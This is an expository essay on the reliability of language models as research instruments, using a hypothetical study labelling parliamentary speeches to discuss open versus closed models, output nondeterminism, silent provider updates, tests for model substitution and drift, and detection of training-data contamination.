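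The speech study mostly doesn't need these measurements. Its output is one of two words, so a script can score it exactly, whereas free text needs a human or automatic judge that makes errors. The team can also send the same speech several times. If 14 of 20 answers are "hostile", the system gives that label about 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Repeating the speeches would show which labels are unstable, although a model can give the same wrong label every time.

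### The dispute over closed models in science

Some researchers want to avoid closed models almost entirely. Michaelov and colleagues recommend open weights wherever possible and consider failure to justify using a closed model valid grounds for rejecting a paper. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (2026), McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues want psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. M. J. Crockett, a psychologist in that group, goes further in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), arguing that robust and reproducible social science cannot depend on models that are opaque, unstable and controlled by executives with very different goals. Crockett wants social scientists to insist on open-source models with transparent documentation, which would probably rule out the many open-weight models with secret training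 data.

Crockett is also concerned about the effect on whole fields. Researchers who depend on the technology industry for tools and funding may drift towards questions that suit the tools and the companies, and a field with a narrow set of methods becomes less innovative. If the speech team checks its labels well, it can answer much of the complaint about opacity and instability, but those checks can't address the combined effect of thousands of teams making the same choice.

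Argyle and colleagues are more permissive. They want researchers to validate a model every time they use it, but they accept one that does the task well enough, without proof that it is the best available. They concede that replication may become impossible when a provider changes or withdraws a model. But they see drawbacks in confining social science to a set of saved models, because newer ones may be better suited to new tasks, and researchers might store thousands of sets of weights that nobody uses again.

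Michaelov and colleagues agree that the public's use of closed models can justify studying them. A study of what voters learn from chatbots has to test the chatbots voters use, and should do so through the same website or app, because Wang and colleagues found that API results can differ. But a chatbot's popularity doesn't justify using it to label parliamentary speeches.

The claim that closed models are more capable matters more to the speech team. Michaelov and colleagues reply that this claim is a comparison, and closed models cannot reliably support comparisons, so reported performance alone is a poor reason to choose a closed model. Their warning is fair for published scores, but a team can compare models on its own material.

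In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) compared five open-weight models with four commercial ones on 34 political science labelling tasks, most of them with 500 texts. The main score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For a two-way label such as "hostile", it combines the share of texts labelled hostile that are hostile with the share of hostile texts that the model finds. Hilbig compared the best model from each group on every task. The commercial models scored 0.015 higher on average, and an open-weight model did at least as well on 9 of the 34 tasks. The average gap was 0.004 on tasks with two classes, like the one in the speech study, but about 0.05 on the most complex tasks.

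Even this small lead may come from how the models were run rather than from better models. Hilbig let OpenAI's models reason before answering but turned reasoning off in the open-weight models, and used features of the commercial APIs to keep answers in the right format. The credit assignment problem also affects the evidence about whether closed models are better.

Open models are also cheaper to run than they used to be. Hilbig ran all five open-weight models on one laptop with 32 GB of memory. The most accurate, Gemma 4 31B, took about 29 minutes to process 500 texts, so 100,000 texts of similar length would take about four days. Gemma 4 26B was nearly as accurate and would take about a day. Long speeches would take more time. GPT-5.5 would cost about $430 for 100,000 texts, based on Hilbig's calculation of $71 for 16,425. Any of the five open-weight models fits on an ordinary disk, so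 saving a copy for a single study is not a great burden, even if doing so for a whole discipline might be. Running a model locally still takes some skill, but Michaelov and colleagues point to software that makes it easier. They also point to public services such as the US National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers free access to the internal states of open-weight models.

Many researchers already use open-weight models, though perhaps not for the reasons advocates of open weights give. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles to find which models scientists had used. The analysis focused on papers that used only one family of models, a rough sign that the model was a tool and not part of a comparison. Among these papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, by which time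 the share using open-weight families had reached 44.0%. About 60% of the open-weight models used were Chinese, mostly Qwen. Papers from Chinese institutions were much more likely than others to use Chinese open-weight models, but no more likely to use open-weight models from elsewhere. Dunivin concludes that the trend reflects the rise of particular suppliers more than a commitment to open science.

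Open weights do not make a measurement valid. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers with an open model may still choose irrelevant test data, use labels that do not capture the concept, or test the model on material it has already seen. In Hilbig's benchmark, the best average F1 of any model, open or closed, was only 0.668. When Hilbig sent ten texts per request instead of one, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of the items in one task, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68% in another. Other researchers could reproduce Gemma's failures with a saved copy of the model, but that would not make its labels more useful.

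### A proof compared with a label

None of the three problems matters when people can check an output without relying on the model that produced it. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It states that, however many variables such a polynomial has, at least one must have an influence no smaller than a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's value and *d* is its degree. This implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

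According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, accepted it. Aaronson, the computer scientist who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof himself when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

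The system that found the proof is more opaque than anything the speech team would use. The public cannot send requests to the model, and Aaronson does not know how much PSI's own software contributed. But the theorem would still stand if Anthropic deleted the model. Mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but they can do this by reading the statement, without knowing where the proof came from.

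The certificate covers only the theorem. It does not establish how much human help the system had, whether it would solve another problem, or whether PSI's software was responsible for the success. Readers must rely on PSI's account that an AI system found the proof. Showing that the system is good at mathematics in general would involve all the difficulties of evaluating a closed model.

Trained readers set the standard for whether a speech is hostile, though they sometimes disagree, and no program can certify the answer. If the model agrees with them on 92% of a random sample of 500 speeches, the rate for the whole set is probably between 90% and 94%. The readers would then dispute roughly 8,000 labels, and the team would not know which ones. Statistical correction can reduce the resulting error, but the comparison between parties could still be wrong if most of the disputed labels are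 on one party's speeches.

The team could check part of the model's work by having it quote the words that make a speech hostile. A script could then confirm that the quotation appears in the speech, but not that the words are hostile or that the speaker meant them seriously. A narrower research question could also remove the need to trust the model. If the claim were only that some member had called an opponent a traitor, the model could search for an example and a person could read the speech it found. The search could not show that no member had ever done so, because the model might have missed a speech.

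## Which system answered, and is it still the same one?

When the speech team pays for a named model, it assumes that the provider serves that model, that the system behaves as it did last month, and that repeated calls with the same speech give the same label. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. A provider could serve the same cheaper model in place of the named one for a year, and an honest provider's model may label the same speech differently in two calls ten seconds apart. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which deals with identifying the models inside coding agents, notes that a claim about identity may concern a model family, one version, an endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests) or the routing of a single request. Evidence for one of these claims does not prove the others.

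### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Researchers who want repeatable labels usually set the temperature to zero. A model gives each possible next token *i* a raw score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

As T approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets almost all of the probability, so at zero the software picks that token. If the scores were always the same, the answer would be too, but computers round numbers, and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The processors that run language models keep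 more digits, but they perform billions of additions for each token.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why the order of additions varies. Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the order based on the batch's shape. The model's scores for a speech can therefore depend on how busy the service is. The differences are tiny, but they can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". The model picks "eggs" in one run, but slightly different rounding could put another word ahead. In a long answer, the model then computes all later tokens from different text.

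Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues observed this variation in a commercial product in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the token log probabilities it returned, which fluctuated around an average. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that fixing the random seed and processing each request alone do not guarantee identical outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes specially written software that gives identical outputs whatever the batch. A team with an open-weight model could install such software, but a customer of a closed model has to accept whatever the provider runs.

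Most of the team's labels should be unaffected, because in clear cases one label is much more probable than the other. Labels for borderline speeches may flip. Models that reason at length before answering are probably less stable, since a change anywhere in the reasoning could lead to a different conclusion. The team needs to measure this variation before looking for changes over time, or it may mistake ordinary noise for a model update.

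### How commercial systems have changed

In 2023, soon after researchers began to depend on commercial models, OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code, by Thursday. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. After criticism, OpenAI offered temporary access to researchers whose applications it approved. At the time, it kept dated versions of its newer models for three months, whereas Anthropic now promises a year.

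A replacement can behave very differently from the model before it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 gave in March but mostly left out in June, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The June version called almost every number composite. Because half of the numbers were prime, that was enough to score about 50%, and it would have scored nearly 100% on a test of only composite numbers. The speech team could be misled in the same way if a new version tended to answer "not hostile" and the team's test sample contained few hostile speeches.

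Both GPT-4 versions had public dates, so a careful customer could have known which one they were using. A silent update changes a deployed system's behaviour without public notice, and the provider may not intend the change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions.

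*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, July 2026) records how such changes can affect a research measurement. The researchers asked models from four families (Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini) to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about kinship and evolution, then claimed that migration harms populations by eroding their genetic continuity, a conclusion mainstream biologists reject. The researchers collected ratings in four periods between October 2025 and February 2026. Through the APIs, they set the temperature to zero and repeated each request 20 to 30 times. On the websites, they entered the prompts by hand and opened a new chat for each run.

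| System | Period | Mean through the API | Mean on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27 October to 3 November 2025 | 24.8 | 33.2 (from 10 to 92) |
| Grok 4 | 8 to 11 November 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 (nearly constant) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 23 to 24 November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14 to 15 February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 (mostly zeros) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 to 15 February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 |
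| GPT-5.2 | 14 to 15 February 2026 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

Grok 4's mean rating on the website more than doubled within two weeks, with no documented change of version, while its API rating did not change. A researcher who monitored only the API would have missed this. Scarso and colleagues attribute the increase to a silent change in configuration, and note that on 7 November Elon Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts. Alternatively, the website might have switched to another model, possibly Grok 4 Fast, which gave a rating of exactly 70 in all 20 of its API runs later that month, close to the new website mean. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

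The gap of almost 70 points for Grok 4.1 Fast in February also needs careful interpretation. Thirteen of the 15 website runs returned 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42, so the mean of 5.5 does not represent a typical run. In one run, Grok answered 40 and then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros reflect a malfunction more than a judgement. Results under the same model name clearly differed between the two interfaces, but this does not show that the website's assessment of the claim had become much more sceptical.

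The models could handle the rating task in general. All of them gave 95 to 100 to a statement of basic evolutionary theory and 0 to 5 to the discredited idea that children inherit the muscles their parents build by exercise. But the study used only one contested claim and at most a few dozen runs per condition, and the first two periods were exploratory and covered four models. The websites' temperature setting was unknown and could account for some of the wider spread there. The speech team can't use these numbers to estimate how much its own labels might shift, but they do show that a result from one interface or month can be badly wrong for another.

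The study also found that at temperature zero, GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the statement in 6 of 20 API runs in November and gave a number in the other 14. A count of labels could easily hide this variation. If the speech team's model sometimes refused to label harsh speeches and the script skipped the refusals, the unlabeled speeches would not be a random sample.

### Testing whether a host serves the model it names

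Model substitution occurs when a host serves a different model, or an altered version such as a quantized copy, under the advertised name. Asking the model its name is a poor check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually give only their family and developer. Even that answer often changed when a system prompt told them they were Llama. Researchers have developed statistical tests that instead compare a host's answers with those of the genuine model.

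Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. In their main test, the auditor chooses 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article to continue, and collects about ten answers per prompt from the host. The auditor then collects the same number from the published weights, run on a trusted machine. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The test statistic is

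D = (average similarity within the host's answers) + (average similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To see how large D could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates D each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the original.

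In simulations, the test had a median power (the probability of raising an alarm when there is a real difference) of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the genuine Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. On a set of programming problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that the answers are worse.

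The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one answer per prompt from the host:

1. The auditor sends the host 100 ordinary prompts, which a dishonest host would find hard to recognise as a test, and generates 100 answers to each on a local copy of the genuine model.
2. The local model ranks all possible tokens at each position in an answer, from most to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains.
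3. The auditor finds where the host's answer falls among the 100 local ones when all are in order of score.
4. If the host runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so over many prompts the positions should be evenly spread. The auditor tests whether they are.

This test detected most substitutions better than model equality testing did, but neither could reliably detect mildly quantized (8-bit) versions of Gemma and Mistral. Model equality testing also raised a false alarm about one host of Mistral every time, which Zhu and colleagues traced to a missing space at the start of each answer. *DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests check whether a host's answers fit the reference model's distribution. A pass therefore doesn't establish with certainty which model labelled any particular speech.

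Hosts may also have good reasons to depart from the auditor's settings. They choose their own temperatures, add default system prompts or discourage repetition. A dishonest host, meanwhile, may replace only one answer in ten. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, try to separate these cases. They reason that an honest setting shifts all of a host's answers together, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The test has four steps:

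1. The auditor collects 200 answers, one per prompt, and has the claimed model compute how surprising it finds each token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability).
2. For each answer, the auditor adds up the surprise beyond what the model would expect, and divides by its standard deviation: z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ². Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ its expected value and σₜ² its variance.
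3. The auditor finds the one temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which absorbs much of the effect of the host's settings.
4. The auditor counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest use would explain. The limit comes from simulated audits of the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that served the model they claimed to, either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on each. They also built mixtures in which a substitute wrote 10% of the answers. The test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. In the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, the power was 0.42, 0.33 and zero. Doubling the number of requests raised the first two to 0.71 and 0.62 but left the third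 at zero. An outdated version of the right model is thus the hardest substitute to detect, and a host that had failed to update would be serving one.

Audits of an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt raised alarms 79% of the time when answers were short and 99% of the time when they were long. An alarm may therefore mean that the endpoint is running the right model, but with a setting the auditor did not count as legitimate.

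### Why a closed model cannot pass the same test

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both require the auditor to run the claimed model. Only the provider and its partners can run a closed model, and Zhu and colleagues accept that their method is limited to open models. Model equality testing needs only samples of text, so the auditor can replace the local copy with answers from the same API at an earlier date or from another endpoint. This tests whether the two sets of answers come from the same model, but confirming that it is the claimed model would require a trusted copy, which no outsider has. If the provider had used a quantized model from the first day, for example, answers from January and March would match even though the customer never had the full model.

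A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can at least compare the reseller with the official API. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a behavioural fingerprint, which *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) defines as a pattern in a model's responses to selected prompts. The pattern might be in fixed phrases, the distribution of answers or the way the model reasons. *KBF* uses obscure numerical facts. Most models know the common facts and answer very obscure questions inconsistently, but a model answers some questions between these extremes consistently, often with a wrong answer that other models do not give.

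The auditor collects questions that the official API answers consistently, then asks them again to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, the answers changed on 4.3% of 681 questions. The reseller fails if its answers to the same questions differ from the official ones significantly more often than a cautious upper estimate of that rate. In trials with 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that could have benefited a reseller, with no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine endpoints. It then flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, and 6 of those 7 were for Claude models. One platform's answers for Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official ones on 47.9% of the questions. Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would take further evidence. A reseller that recognised the questions could evade the test by passing them on to the genuine model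 and using a cheaper one for everything else.

The speech team can avoid this source of doubt by using the provider's API directly. Scarso and colleagues did so after ratings obtained through OpenRouter differed by up to 10 points from those obtained directly.

Fingerprints also vary in what they can distinguish. A method for recognising a model family should be insensitive to small modifications, so a fingerprint that correctly identifies Claude may be useless for checking whether Claude has been silently updated since January. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of full-precision models from that of their quantized versions, and the accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% in earlier work on telling different models apart.

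### Watching a system for changes

To monitor a closed model, the team can send the same prompts at intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a service that does this with 800 very short requests at a time, usually every few hours. It converts the answers into numerical vectors, measures the distance between the new and old sets, and accumulates evidence until there is enough to report a change. In trials on the researchers' own server, the service detected a new model, different serving software or different quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

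Leshin and colleagues monitored the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several hosts in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable, but almost every check of an endpoint at DeepInfra indicated a change. In December, the monitoring service raised an alarm about another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. An alarm can therefore be correct even if nobody has changed the model's weights.

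Other methods use the most sensitive signals. The log-probability method of Chauvin and colleagues needs only one token of input and one of output per request, and can detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Their later method, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature zero. To find them, it sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. A slight change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. The host's public change log confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different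 model with 14 billion.

The speech team can build a simple version from one of its own speeches. Suppose that it picks a borderline speech as a fixed probe and sends it 200 times in January, with settings that allow the answer to vary. The model answers "hostile" 120 times, or 60%. In March, the same request gives "hostile" in 90 of 200 calls, or 45%. If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the common rate would be 210/400, or 52.5%. The standard error of the difference would be

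√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.050,

so z = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.050 ≈ 3.0. A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

This is good evidence that the system now responds differently to the probe, provided the calls were independent. Calls sent within a minute may all reach the same few machines under the same load, so spreading the 200 over several days would be better. Using more probes also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 unrelated probes and no real change, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one reached a z of 3.0. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the system is unchanged, because a fall from 60% to 55% would give a z of only about 1.0. The team would need roughly 1,500 calls on each occasion to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

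The result does not show what changed. The provider might have replaced the weights, edited a hidden prompt, adjusted a filter or moved to other hardware. The result also does not show whether the January or the March answers were closer to those of human readers, or how far the other labels have moved. The odds of "hostile" on the probe fell from 1.5 to about 0.82. If the odds for every speech fell by the same proportion, a speech that the model used to call hostile 99% of the time would still get that label about 98% of the time. So a large shift on a borderline probe could leave most labels unchanged. There could also be a serious change in the labels for one party's speeches that this probe does not measure.

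To find out, the team would have to relabel a random sample of speeches from both parties and compare the new labels with the old ones. It can also limit the effect of an update in advance by sending all 100,000 speeches in random order. If it labelled one party's speeches in January and the other's in March, the effect of an update in February could be mistaken for a difference between the parties. Random order would split each party's speeches between the old and new systems in about the same proportions.

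## Whether the model has already seen the study's material

Even a model that never changes can pass an audit because its training data included the test material. Suppose the speech team checks the model's labels against codings that another research group put online in 2021. The model may have been trained on those codings and may partly be repeating them. Contamination is the presence of a study's test or source material in a model's training data. The team can't search a closed model's training data, but it can look for indirect signs of contamination or design the study so that contamination would hardly matter.

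### What the model may have seen

| Material in the training data | Example in the speech study | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The items | The official record of parliament | Small, because the text of a speech does not reveal how readers would code it |
| The answers | The 2021 codings | Agreement looks better on those speeches than it would on others |
| The published finding | Articles reporting that one party is more hostile | The model may lean towards "hostile" for that party in doubtful cases |
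| The researchers' own queries | Pilot prompts containing speeches with the team's labels | A later version of the model may have trained on the team's test |

Most large models have probably seen the speeches in training, since parliaments publish them, but it is a bigger problem if they have also seen the codings. Suppose 300 of the team's 500 reference labels come from the 2021 dataset, and the model repeats these with 98% accuracy but agrees with readers on only 80% of the other 200 speeches. Overall agreement would be (294 + 160) / 500, or 90.8%, but agreement would be only 80% on speeches that nobody has coded, which make up nearly all of the 100,000.

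Michaelov and colleagues warn that researchers can also put a test set into the training data themselves, by submitting it to a model whose provider trains on users' queries.

### Replication or recall

A model's knowledge of published findings matters most when the model stands in for human participants. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments. But textbooks report the results of many such experiments, so a model could produce the expected answer without behaving like a participant.

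Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate the two with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch's participants had to say which of three lines matched a reference line after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. Bose gave language models the textbook task and an altered version in which they matched strings of symbols. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented the task as routine.

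When the prompt did not name the experiment or assign a personality, the three models almost never conformed. When it named the experiment and told the model to be warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook task but only 3.8% on the altered task, as one would expect if it was recalling the original. The textbook result alone would have looked like a successful replication. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B went from 0% to 83.3% on the textbook task when the prompt only named the experiment. It sometimes stated the right answer and then gave the group's answer instead. Bose notes that the name may work as an instruction, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the model would have recognised the experiment unaided.

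Recall cannot explain every accurate prediction. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate responses to 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 measured effects. According to Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the model was just as accurate on studies published after its training. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models fail in new scenarios that differ too much from their training data. Both can be true, because a new survey experiment may closely resemble older ones.

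### Asking for the material back

The simplest probe is to ask the model what it remembers. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 papers and what effect size each had reported. The model claimed to recall 14, but none of its effect sizes came within 0.20 of the published value. This is some evidence that it was not copying the numbers. But a model's claim to remember a paper may be false, and a model that cannot state a result on request may still be biased towards it.

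A completion probe gives the model the start of a text and checks whether it continues word for word. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) accept this as strong evidence if the output is long (about 50 tokens, or two to three sentences), hard to guess and not copied from the prompt. A stock phrase thanking an honourable member would prove nothing. Reproducing a speech would show only that the model had seen the speech, perhaps in a newspaper, not that it had seen the 2021 codings. To test for the codings, the team could supply the first rows of the data file and ask for the next ones. Correct labels would be weak evidence, since a good model could work them out, but correct row numbers or coders' notes would be hard to explain unless the model had seen the file.

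### The ordering test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test with a known false-alarm rate. It requires an exchangeable dataset, one whose items could equally well have come in any order, for instance because its creators shuffled them. A model that has trained on the file several times may have learned which item follows which. The basic test has three steps:

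1. The auditor joins the items in their published order and obtains the model's log probability for the whole text.
2. The auditor shuffles the items *m* times and obtains the log probability of each new order.
3. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (*m* + 1).

With 99 shuffles, p is 0.01 if no shuffled order scores higher than the published one. If the model never saw the dataset, the published order is one of 100 random orders, each equally likely to score highest. The model may generally give higher scores to certain orders, such as those that place similar items together, but the published order is no more likely than the others to benefit from this.

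Very small p-values would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the dataset into blocks, compare the published order with the average shuffled order within each block, and use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. They tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model after planting test sets in its training data. For sets that appeared ten times or more, p was below one in ten billion. The test missed all three sets that appeared only once in the main trial, and the threshold for detection was around four copies.

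The test needs the log probability of a text the auditor supplies, despite the words "black box" in the title. Current closed models do not provide this, so the speech team could run the test only on an open-weight model. The team would also need a file whose entries are in an arbitrary order. Parliamentary records run in date order, and a model might assign a higher probability to that order simply because it has learned how events unfolded. Even with a shuffled file, the test looks only for verbatim copies of the dataset, so it would not detect an article that discussed some of the codings.

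### Membership inference and its controls

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) posed the more general problem of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. With language models, tests usually look for text that the model predicts unusually well. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites work in which such tests barely beat guessing on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. Those models were trained on most texts only about once, among a vast number of others, and many texts outside the training data closely resembled texts in it.

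Some tests seemed to do much better, but their evaluations were easier than intended. To evaluate a test, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that were not, and they often took the second group from after the model's cutoff date. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that used only the texts, without querying a model. These classifiers beat the best reported membership test on all eight evaluation sets they examined.

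One set contained Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and after the start of 2023. The best membership test identified 43.2% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Checking the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on its words identified 94.7%. Another set matched books from Project Gutenberg by publication date, but the site had changed the format of its prefaces, including some links from .htm to .html. Even scientific papers from February and March 2023 differed slightly, partly because GPT-4 came out in March. Das and colleagues do not show that the membership tests relied only on such clues, but scores on these sets cannot rule that out.

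Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that membership tests cannot prove that a production model was trained on a particular text. Proof would require knowing the test's false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it would flag the model if the company had left the text out. Outsiders cannot train a version of the model without the text, and testing other texts is an imperfect substitute. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a company removed her books from its data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version because it was trained on reviews and fan pages. Newspaper quotations from a speech could have the same effect.

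A sound control set therefore has to come from the same pool as the suspected texts, and the texts available for training must have been selected from that pool at random. Publishing the selected texts must also not have influenced other training material. An auditor can then check that a classifier without access to the model does no better than guessing at telling the two sets apart. Das and colleagues recommend using models with official random splits of their data, such as those trained on the Pile, a public text collection. But a low false-alarm rate on those models does not show that the rate is also low on a closed one.

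Zhang and colleagues suggest a control for people who have not yet published, which is to hide a random string, called a canary, in a web page. If the owner draws the string at random from 1,000 possibilities, a model that was not trained on the page has at most a 10/1,000, or 1%, chance of ranking it among the ten most probable. A group about to release codings could do this, but it is too late for the 2021 dataset. Whoever ran the test would again need log probabilities.

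The same problem of controls affects comparisons of performance before and after a cutoff date. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data science programming, compared 904 tasks based on Stack Overflow questions from before June 2024 with 96 based on later ones. Pass rates were 3.5 points lower on average for the later tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. With only 96 later tasks, each model's later rate has a standard error of about five points, so either change could be chance. *DSEffi-Bench* treats the comparison as a sensitivity check. A model released in 2026 may also have trained on questions from late 2024. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledges using some data from after its official cutoffs.

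If the speech team found lower agreement on recent speeches, the cause might be contamination of the older ones or new political topics that are harder to judge. The team could check whether human readers also disagree more about the recent speeches, which would suggest that the new topics are harder.

### A test that needs only text

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, presented a test that does not need probabilities. It compares the model's predictions with and without related text in front of them:

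1. The auditor takes 100 documents from a dataset and finds, for each, the three most similar documents in the same dataset.
2. In each document, the auditor picks up to 16 positions where the preceding words also occur in the similar documents.
3. At each position, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the document alone and once with extracts from the similar documents in front.
4. The auditor counts how often the extracts turn a wrong prediction into a right one, and how often they do the reverse. The score is the share of these changes that made the prediction worse.

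The extracts should mostly help when the text is unfamiliar to the model, and are more likely to interfere when the model has memorised it. The whole test takes at most 3,200 requests.

Lau and colleagues tried the test on 11 open models with known training data. They set each model's threshold using only unseen datasets from the other models' trials. The test detected 116 of 129 datasets that the models had trained on (89.9%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that they had not (5.0%). Six of the nine false alarms involved one set of 2025 patents, perhaps because the Pile contains older patents in a similar style. Results were much weaker for single documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen documents, the test detected only about 17% of those in the training data. The speech team could not use it to determine whether the model had seen a particular speech.

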